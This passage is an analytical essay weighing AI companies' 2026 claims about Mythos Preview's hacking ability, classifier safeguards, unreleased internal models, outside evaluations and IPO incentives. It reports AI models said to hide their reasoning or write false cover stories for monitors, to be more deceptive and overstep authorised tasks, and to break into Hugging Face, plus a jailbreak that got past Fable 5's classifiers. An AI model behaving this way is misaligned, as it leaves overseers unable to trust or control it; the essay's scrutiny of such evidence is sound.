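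Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (22 May 2026) reported that the company had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and that Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, had assessed 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were both real and severe. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs in its own systems and thought the model's false-positive rate was better than that of human testers.

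Khlaaf's first criticism was fair in April, but these figures largely answer it. They don't fully answer her second, because most of Anthropic's comparisons were with its own earlier models. She was partly right about independent checking, since the AI Security Institute and other chosen testers had access, but an ordinary researcher who doubted the company did not. Cloudflare had free use of the model, so its praise should count for slightly less.

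Outsiders could check more of this once Anthropic published a ledger of the flaws it had reported. Garrity (2026) works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, and reviewed the ledger in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Almost five months after the launch, Anthropic counted 26,153 findings, but only 2,736 had reached the ledger. The ledger listed 202 as fixed and 245 as withdrawn. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes, and Garrity could not reconcile the two fix counts.

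Withdrawals make up 9% of the findings in the ledger, which is roughly consistent with Anthropic's claim that over 91% of its findings are real, though the share could grow as maintainers work through the rest. Garrity thinks the claim is doubtful because there are more withdrawals than fixes, but this is the wrong comparison because most of the findings were still waiting to be fixed.

The ledger is more damaging on severity. Of the flaws rated by both the model and the software's maintainers, the model rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Even so, if the 6,202 open-source findings were confirmed at the rate reviewers found in May, and maintainers downgraded them as they did in the ledger, about 3,000 severe flaws would remain. That is still "thousands", without counting anything the partners found in their own software.

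### Could cheaper tools have found them?

Epoch AI also counted the severe flaws that 21 notable organisations had publicly recorded, and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. Project Glasswing is the obvious explanation, but it gave those organisations money as well as a model. Spending far more on looking for flaws would have uncovered more of them even with last year's tools. Epoch AI therefore could not say how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws on a fixed budget.

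Some comparisons between models hold the effort roughly constant. On a private Anthropic benchmark that asks models to find flaws in open-source programs, Mythos Preview made the program crash in 76.7% of cases, compared with 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, a later model on general sale. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6, though it may have searched harder the second time. On this evidence, Mythos Preview was better than other Claude models at finding flaws, but its lead was much smaller than its lead at exploiting them.

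The most quoted counterexample is curl, a data transfer tool in almost every phone, car and server. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, curl's founder and lead developer, Stenberg (2026), writes that Anthropic offered him access through the Linux Foundation, but he never received it. Someone else ran the scan for him and sent a report in early May. The model examined 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, the curl team accepted one, of low severity. Three were false positives, and one was a bug with no effect on security. The report also described about twenty other bugs, nearly all of them real.

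Stenberg concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing", because he saw no sign that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws than earlier AI tools. Those tools had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. He acknowledged that curl was only one project, and that finding new bugs gets harder as developers fix the easy ones.

Curl had more flaws to find than the Mythos Preview scan reported, so a lack of flaws does not excuse the model's result. In late May, Stenberg wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* that the project had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, one of them from the Mythos scan. Security researchers were sending more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025, and many of them were using AI. People without access to Mythos Preview found most of the twelve. One scan by one person is not a thorough test, but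 this is good evidence that researchers did not need a restricted model to find useful flaws.

AISLE, a start-up that sells its own AI system for finding flaws, went further by giving small, cheap models the pieces of code that contained Anthropic's showcased flaws, as Fort describes in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. All eight models spotted the flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system, including one that cost only 11 cents per million tokens (word fragments). One of the eight fully worked out a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system.

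The task was much easier than the one Mythos Preview had faced. AISLE had already picked out the right function from a huge codebase and explained some of the context, whereas Mythos Preview had to find it. After a reader raised the question, AISLE also gave six of the models a corrected version of the FreeBSD code, three times each. They still reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs, so flagging the original code does not show that they had really detected its flaw.

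In the comments on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, Fort replied that critics were confusing these small experiments with the performance of AISLE's full system. AISLE has an obvious interest in saying that the system around a model matters more than the model, but the full system's results support that claim better than the experiments do. Fort writes in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that the system found three more vulnerabilities in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished scanning the same code, and that FreeBSD's developers confirmed them.

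The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* took such results as a sign that public models were closer to Mythos than Anthropic implied. The security expert Bruce Schneier was blunter in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, where he called the project "a fantastic PR move" and said it was untrue that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. The latter claim goes beyond the evidence, which leaves the size of Mythos's advantage uncertain but does not show that there was none.

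AISLE's findings, which critics used against Anthropic, also support the decision to restrict the model. Fort concedes that Mythos Preview stands out in the creative part of building an exploit, but says defenders need full exploits much less often than they need to find and fix flaws. If he is right, defenders without Mythos Preview could do most of their work with models already on sale, and the restriction mainly withheld the exploit-building ability that attackers wanted. But his argument also gives reason to doubt that the Glasswing partners needed this particular model as urgently as Anthropic suggested.

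### Fable 5 and the charge of theatre

On 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduces one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5, the public version, uses separate AI systems called classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flags a request, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which doesn't have the cybersecurity block, only to Glasswing partners.

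Gary Marcus saw this as proof that the April warning had been for show. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he wrote that the world had not ended, that Anthropic's valuation had risen sharply, and that the company had now "tacked some guardrails on" and put the model on sale. He noted that some of Anthropic's leaders had worked on GPT-2 at OpenAI, and described their method as "scare, hype, release".

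Part of this charge misstates what happened. In April Anthropic had already said that it hoped to offer models of this class to everyone once it could block their most dangerous uses. When it released one in June, it withheld the cyber capabilities it had warned about (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In October it was still vetting security professionals through a three-level programme before giving them fuller access. If Anthropic had only wanted a dramatic story, it could have dropped the restriction after the coverage.

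The absence of disaster is also weak evidence, because the public never had the model without safeguards. GPT-5.5 is a better test because it was close to the early Mythos Preview in hacking ability, and its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. This suggests that a slightly weaker model was not too dangerous to sell, but the April version of Mythos Preview was considerably better at building exploits.

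Marcus has a stronger case on timing. On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of such models. Eighteen days later it said its own were ready. It later said it had doubled the number of people working on the problem in the month before launch. That makes the quick change more believable, but it still looks rushed.

By 22 May, developers had patched only 75 of the 530 severe open-source flaws that Anthropic estimated it had reported, so Anthropic also can't justify the June release by saying that they had used the delay to repair their software. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they could not keep up. Because most of the known flaws were still open, the safety of Fable 5 depended almost entirely on its classifiers.

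The classifiers did fairly well in early tests. Participants in an outside bounty programme spent more than 1,000 hours trying without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that gets round all the safeguards at once. But the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic said it therefore had to shut both models off for all customers.

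According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the reason was that researchers at Amazon had got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and to show how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models already on sale could do the same. It trained a new classifier that blocked the method more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day. This is mostly Anthropic's account. If it is accurate, the episode exposed a gap in the safeguards but did not show that the public could access the abilities Anthropic had warned about.

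Anthropic may also have restricted Mythos Preview in April because it lacked the computing power to serve the public. The prices are consistent with this. After the free credits ran out, Mythos Preview would cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, and Fable 5 cost less than half as much. Even in June, Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in its subscriptions for only two weeks, until it had more capacity. A shortage may well have made the restriction easier to accept. But a company that is only short of capacity can charge more or limit use, and does not need to select customers who maintain critical software or to block questions about hacking.

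### Which parts of the claim hold up?

Anthropic's claim of thousands of severe flaws is probably true, but the model rated many of them as more severe than they were. The claim that these included flaws in every major operating system and browser is harder to judge, because Anthropic gave details for only a few in April.

The claim of a leap in ability is right about building exploits. The leap appears in public benchmarks, simulated networks and Anthropic's own tests, which differ enough that one faulty test could not explain it. "Leap" is too strong for finding flaws. Mythos Preview seems to have been better at this than other models, with fewer false alarms, but the others were already good, and a great deal of new money went into the search at the same time.

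Nobody has properly tested whether the model could surpass "all but the most skilled humans". Mozilla judged it as good as elite security researchers. That judgment is impressive because it comes from people who know the work, but it is a partner's opinion, and none of these tests compared the model with a range of human experts under the same conditions.

Claude Mythos Preview was probably too dangerous to release without safeguards in April. An unrestricted release would have given many unskilled people a tool for building attacks before developers had fixed most of the flaws it could find. Defenders lost relatively little in the meantime because they could search for flaws with other models. The case for withholding the whole model, including its abilities in law, finance and ordinary programming, is much weaker, since the June release showed that Anthropic could separate these from hacking.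 In April, though, it had not yet built the safeguards to do so.

The plan to give defenders a head start worked best for organisations that could repair their own code, such as Mozilla. It worked much less well for volunteer maintainers of open-source software, who received reports faster than they could deal with them. Anthropic had warned that attackers would soon find flaws more cheaply, but by May the immediate problem was a shortage of people to fix them.

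## What can outsiders learn about models that stay inside a company?

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, but a government institute and dozens of companies could still use it. Some other models never leave the company that built them. On 24 November 2026, the news site Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). The report cites more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates.

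According to these sources, both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and have found them difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. One version of the headline called the models "too powerful to ever release", which overstates the article, because some insiders expect a fix.

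OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so had downsides. It also said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. In the replies as Mills quotes them, neither company denies having such models.

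| Claim in the Axios report | Who vouches for it | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models have produced important new mathematics | Anthropic and OpenAI, which published proofs | Yes |
| Unreleased models caused serious security incidents | OpenAI, in the Hugging Face case | Largely |
| New safety requirements could slow OpenAI's releases | An OpenAI spokesperson | Only by watching later releases |
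| The strongest models are hard to contain or control | Unnamed sources | Not without access |
| Some models hide their reasoning or write a false "cover story" for monitors | Unnamed sources | Not without access |
| Many employees think the models are unsafe to release | Unnamed sources | Not without a staff survey |

The unnamed sources deserve some weight. Employees who discuss internal models with a reporter risk their jobs, so most probably meant what they said. But an anonymous source loses nothing if the warning proves wrong, and two dozen people are a small fraction of two companies that employ thousands. "Many employees" could mean a twentieth of the staff or half of it. The worry is partly on the record, though. In September Anthropic's head of alignment, quoting an essay by Dario Amodei, wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

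Insiders may also see more impressive results because they run models with more computing power. Parekh (2026), in *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It*, describes one research run at Anthropic that used 31 million tokens in about 36 hours. He estimates that a customer who used a $200-a-month plan to its limit would get about 3 million in the same time. Part of the gap between what insiders and customers believe could therefore come from how much computing power they can afford, rather than from differences between the models. A well-funded outsider could test this by giving a public model as much computing power as the companies give their own.

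On 28 September Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. That decision, made two months before the Axios report, fits the insiders' account. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The *Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

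Jain spoke under her own name and OpenAI gave up a launch, so this is better evidence of real concern than an anonymous quotation. Still, the tests were OpenAI's own, and a company can have other reasons to skip a version, such as a better one that is nearly ready. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

### Proofs and break-ins

Even when a model stays inside a company, outsiders may be able to examine what it produces. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to present the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped generate proofs for hundreds of other problems. Mathematicians can check a proof without having access to the model or trusting the company.

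Some results are harder for outsiders to check than others. In July Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures. The other is a new way to attack a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) explains that the HAWK attack is extremely easy to verify, because it runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. If Anthropic shares the code, anyone can see whether it recovers secret keys. The AES result only speeds up an attack, and a speedup is harder to confirm. A machine-checked proof can help, but human experts often still have to check that the theorem was stated correctly.

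Published results show that a model can do at least that much. The company chooses which results to publish, and it doesn't have to disclose failed attempts or how much its experts helped. This matters less than usual for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because the best human experts had tried for more than 150 years without success. But a proof doesn't show whether the model hides its reasoning or ignores restrictions, which is what worried the insiders.

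Accidents can reveal more about a company's internal models. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, that company could inspect its own systems. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a brief independent investigation of how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. But outsiders hear only of accidents that reach somebody else's computers or that the developer chooses to disclose.

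### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

A company can also invite an outside evaluator in. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

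METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR. Its main public evidence is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have risen on this index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

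Someone who looked only at public models could easily have missed the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the scores of released models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. That explanation no longer fits once the scores of unreleased models are included.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. Readers cannot follow most of the reasoning behind it, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and, according to METR, redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers.

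That reason is plausible, since rivals would want to know which uses of AI speed up research most. But a company with embarrassing data could give the same reason. METR had some protection against this because it could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It also listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the hidden case is stronger than the public one. He may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

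Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, and its record gives them some reason to. In May METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report drew on too small a staff survey. In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so its expectations probably did not bias it toward that finding.

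Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tries to work out what a doubling in the pace of progress implies. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence. In her model, progress comes from computing power and better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, and better methods used to supply half of all progress, then methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

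Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so output rises with the square root of each. If computing power stays the same, producing two to three times as much output takes four to nine times as much labour. Because researchers use up the easy ideas first, she puts the labour needed at about ten times as much. That is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff report informally.

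The match is weaker support than it seems, because Cotra calls her figure very uncertain and METR had warned in its May review that people rarely give well-calibrated answers to surveys of this kind. The redacted evidence might have let her replace some of the assumptions with data.

### What the companies say about their own speed

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause.

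Anthropic stated in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also read a private version, which was less definite. In that version, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The measurements are too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and the public version was at fault for presenting an uncertain estimate as a definite "not yet".

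In early November, Anthropic said in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment on 5 November, and Cotra concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values below and above the threshold of two, so the public data cannot settle whether Cotra is right. The rule also counts expectations, so Anthropic could declare the threshold met without resolving that question.

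In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings from Anthropic's own models, so it is not independent. It also measures something different from METR's figure. Claude could lead a quarter of the work without speeding up the whole by much if researchers spend most of their time waiting for the rest.

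Google DeepMind gave a very different account in October. The company said it had seen no significant speed-up in its progress, Decrypt reported, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. It attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported. He meant that AI was helping to build its successors.

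Both statements could be true. If new ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory may need increasing help from AI just to keep its old pace. AI would then be a major factor in the gains without speeding up progress. Kavukcuoglu may also have had more recent work in mind, or preferred a more exciting emphasis. An evaluator with access like METR's could ask which gains he meant and look at the data.

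### Who may talk to an evaluator?

Such an evaluator depends on employees who will speak frankly. On 9 October, while METR was still working at Anthropic, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press.

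Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. The three said in a letter that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders have no good way to decide between these accounts without knowing what information the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. Both could be partly right, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing a job that requires talking to evaluators. A company has legitimate secrets, and an evaluator cannot expect employees to share all of them. But whoever is right, other employees who do not know which conversation with METR could get them fired will probably say less in their next interview. Written rules on what staff may tell an evaluator,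 agreed with the evaluator in advance, would reduce this problem, and the company could publish them without revealing technical secrets.

### A network with no planted way in

Testing a model directly reveals more about its abilities than any interview, but outsiders can do this only if the company gives them access. On 1 December the UK government's AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy simulates the computer network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps over five months, and experts reviewed its defences. The builders did not plant a route for the attacker to find, as they had in The Last Ones, an earlier test that Mythos Preview completed in April.

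GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished, and an unrelated fault cut short the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The headline refers to the fastest run, which took five hours. Both Astra models formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen before in its simulations.

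Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the test conditions. The institute switched off the safeguards OpenAI applies in public use. Automated security controls were running, but no security team was watching, so the test did not measure whether the models could avoid detection. The network was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search. The institute also gave the models more initial access than it had intended. They had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold.

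The institute concluded that both models had carried out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish, which supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating for them. Because of the mistake, the models did not have to break in from outside, so "from start to finish" slightly overstates what they did. The institute plans to test attacks that start from outside separately from those that start with an existing foothold.

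Zero Energy was a simulation, so it could not test the rating's other criterion, which concerns unknown flaws in real systems. The security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

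*OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI had announced the Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra at the start of September, while the model was still internal. Three months later, a government institute with no shares in OpenAI had largely confirmed the claim. The institute had also tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before OpenAI released it, so testers do not have to wait for a release. If companies start to keep their strongest models for internal use, as some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI have suggested, outside testers will need that kind of early access to check claims about them.

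### When secrecy may be justified

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps online data private and proves who sent a message. The companies said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and pose no immediate threat to the public. They had told the US government and restricted access to the findings, and they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

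They also urged everyone to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers and relies on different mathematics. According to the statement, the new US standards for it do not share the weaknesses.

If the claim is true, the secrecy is easy to defend. A software company can fix a bug in days, but replacing cryptography across the internet takes years, and a published method would help attackers throughout that time. Anthropic's earlier behaviour fits this explanation. In July it described the attacks on HAWK and AES openly, because they did not affect any system in use. In December, when the affected cryptography was in use, it published almost nothing. But a company that wanted to exaggerate a trivial result could also say that the details were too dangerous to share.

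Indirect evidence makes it unlikely that the companies' claims are baseless. Two fierce competitors reported similar discoveries, and both are bringing forward the replacement of their own cryptography, which takes money and effort, from several years away to the first half of 2027. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which employs many cryptographers of its own, advised an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, and the companies say this advice referred to their findings. According to Digg, *The New York Times* reported that the agency had also asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. But outsiders cannot tell from this evidence which systems are weak or by how much.

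The reassurance is as hard to check as the warning. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, reads the companies' statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic apocalypse is imminent. That is the natural reading, but it depends on OpenAI and Anthropic being right about how quickly someone else could repeat their work. They acknowledge in the statement that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research.

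A partial check might be possible without publishing the method. Independent cryptographers could create a secret key and ask the companies to recover it. Success would prove a full break, but hostile governments would also learn which system to study. If the weakness only makes an attack somewhat faster, the demonstration might be impossible. A safer option is to publish digital fingerprints of reports that could be revealed later, as Anthropic did in April for unfixed software flaws. The joint statement contains no fingerprint and gives no date for releasing the details.

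## What do companies gain from bold claims, and what can false ones cost them?

When outsiders cannot check a company's claim, they often ask what the company gains by making it. They can ask this about Anthropic, which in October 2026 published its prospectus, the document a company must file with the US securities regulator before it first sells shares to the public. The prospectus warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". On 19 November Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, according to *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (Direct Message News, 2026). The shares closed 17% higher on their first day.

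### Computers first, revenue later

An AI company has to order computing power years before it knows what customers will pay for it. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports from an amended prospectus that by early November Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing. That equals about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $17.0 billion a quarter. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. The remaining money would cover about a seventh of the commitments.

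*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that some of these contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, while Anthropic's customers can cut their usage fairly quickly. Anthropic therefore needs investors who expect its sales to keep growing very fast, and a forecast of enormously powerful AI within a few years gives them a reason to expect that growth.

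Forecasting too cautiously is also expensive. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. It mainly blamed $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than power ordered years ahead, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Anthropic admits that it had underestimated how much computing it would need. So a company has an honest reason to make bold forecasts, at least internally.

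The commitments are also some evidence of what Anthropic's managers believe. They could ruin the company if demand collapsed, so the managers presumably expect demand to grow. But much of the money at risk belongs to investors, which weakens this evidence, and someone can expect sales to grow for years without believing that AGI is near.

### What five percentage points are worth

A small change in the chance of AGI can greatly change what a company seems to be worth. Suppose an investor thinks a company will be worth $5 trillion if it builds AGI and $300 billion if it doesn't. The investor multiplies each value by its probability and adds the results:

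- **5% chance of AGI:** 0.05 × $5,000 billion + 0.95 × $300 billion = $535 billion
- **10% chance of AGI:** 0.10 × $5,000 billion + 0.90 × $300 billion = $770 billion

Raising the estimated chance of AGI from 5% to 10% has added $235 billion, or 44%, to the company's value. Nobody can measure the difference between those two chances, so an investor who is persuaded of the higher figure cannot find out that it was wrong. The increase also depends heavily on how much the company would be worth if AGI arrived, which is just as hard to know. If it would be worth only $1 trillion, the same change would raise its value today by about 10%.

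The expected date of AGI also affects a company's value. An investor who wants a return of 20% a year would pay about $2.9 trillion today for $5 trillion in three years, but only about $810 billion for $5 trillion in ten years. If the chance of AGI is 10% and the $300 billion is unchanged, moving AGI's arrival from ten years away to three raises the company's value from about $351 billion to $559 billion. A claim that AGI is imminent can therefore add a lot to a company's value even if it persuades nobody that AGI is more likely.

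Sensible investors will not take a chief executive's claims at face value. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 5% chance that AGI is near, and assumes that chief executives announce it 95% of the time when it is near and 80% of the time when it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the announcement raises the investor's estimate only to 5.9%. With the original $5 trillion prize, that still adds about $41 billion in expected value.

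Under the same assumptions, a chief executive who keeps quiet lowers the investor's estimate to 1.3% and the company's value from $535 billion to $361 billion. The probabilities are invented, but silence lowers the estimate whenever companies with good prospects are more likely to boast than companies with bad ones. Once most companies in an industry make bold claims, a modest one looks weak, so no company can easily stop on its own.

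This pressure is greatest when rivals need money from the same investors. In June 2026 Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* noted that three American companies might go public that year valued at more than $1 trillion each, which no company had done on a US exchange. Google was also planning to raise $80 billion for its AI projects.

### Shares, recruits, customers and headlines

A higher valuation lets a company raise the same money by selling less of itself. A company raising $50 billion must sell about 9% of its shares at a valuation of $535 billion, but only 6.5% at $770 billion. Founders and staff who own shares also get richer. Expectations can move these prices a long way in two weeks, without a matching improvement in the company's models. Anthropic's shares fell below the offer price within a week of the sale and stood about 45% above it by 4 December, *Fortune* reported.

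Bold claims help with recruitment because many researchers want to do important work. If they believe AGI is near, they may join a frontier company to influence how it is developed, and if they believe it is dangerous, to make it safer. Samin, in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, accuses Anthropic of exploiting this. He argues that OpenAI once attracted talent through its non-profit structure, and that Anthropic now does so by publicly telling people worried about AI what they want to hear, while lobbying against regulation. But staff who join because they take a company's warnings seriously may later object to what it does. An Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 with a public warning about the company's direction, which is unlikely to have helped recruitment or the share sale.

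Customers may buy because they fear being left behind. A bank that expects AGI in two years has a reason to sign a contract now, before it knows what it will use the model for. This would help explain why many companies have plans for AI agents but few have deployed them.

Fear is a poor explanation for most of Anthropic's sales, though. The company reported in its prospectus a net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. Customers who bought out of fear and got little from it would be unlikely to increase their spending that much. About 250 customers each brought in more than $10 million over twelve months. Anthropic also depends on a few very large customers, including Microsoft and SpaceX, which compete with it and presumably aren't easily frightened by its announcements.

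Bold claims bring companies free press coverage. Journalists who would ignore a slightly better coding tool will report that its maker expects superintelligence. GPT-2 became famous outside the field largely because OpenAI withheld it. But attention helps a company only if it leads to one of the other gains, and it can also attract critics, regulators and lawyers.

### Did the money follow the claims?

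If bold claims bring in money, the claims should come before the funding. The table lists the main funding rounds of OpenAI and Anthropic alongside their leaders' claims. The figures up to March 2026 come from company announcements and press reports. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on Anthropic's plans to go public, gives the size and valuation of the May round, and AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* compares that valuation with revenue. In the last column, "a year" mostly means the run-rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to twelve months.

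| Round | Claim at about that time | Raised | Valuation | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2023 | Altman's essay on planning for AGI, a month later | $10 billion | $29 billion | About $28 million in 2022 |
| Anthropic, May 2023 | Amodei signs a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, a week later | $450 million | About $4 billion | From almost nothing to about $100 million a year during 2023 |
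| OpenAI, October 2024 | Superintelligence in "a few thousand days", nine days earlier | $6.6 billion | $157 billion | About $3.7 billion in 2024 |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | AI to write 90% of code within six months, a week later | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | About $1 billion a year in January |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "We know how to build AGI", three months earlier | Up to $40 billion | $300 billion | About $10 billion a year by June |
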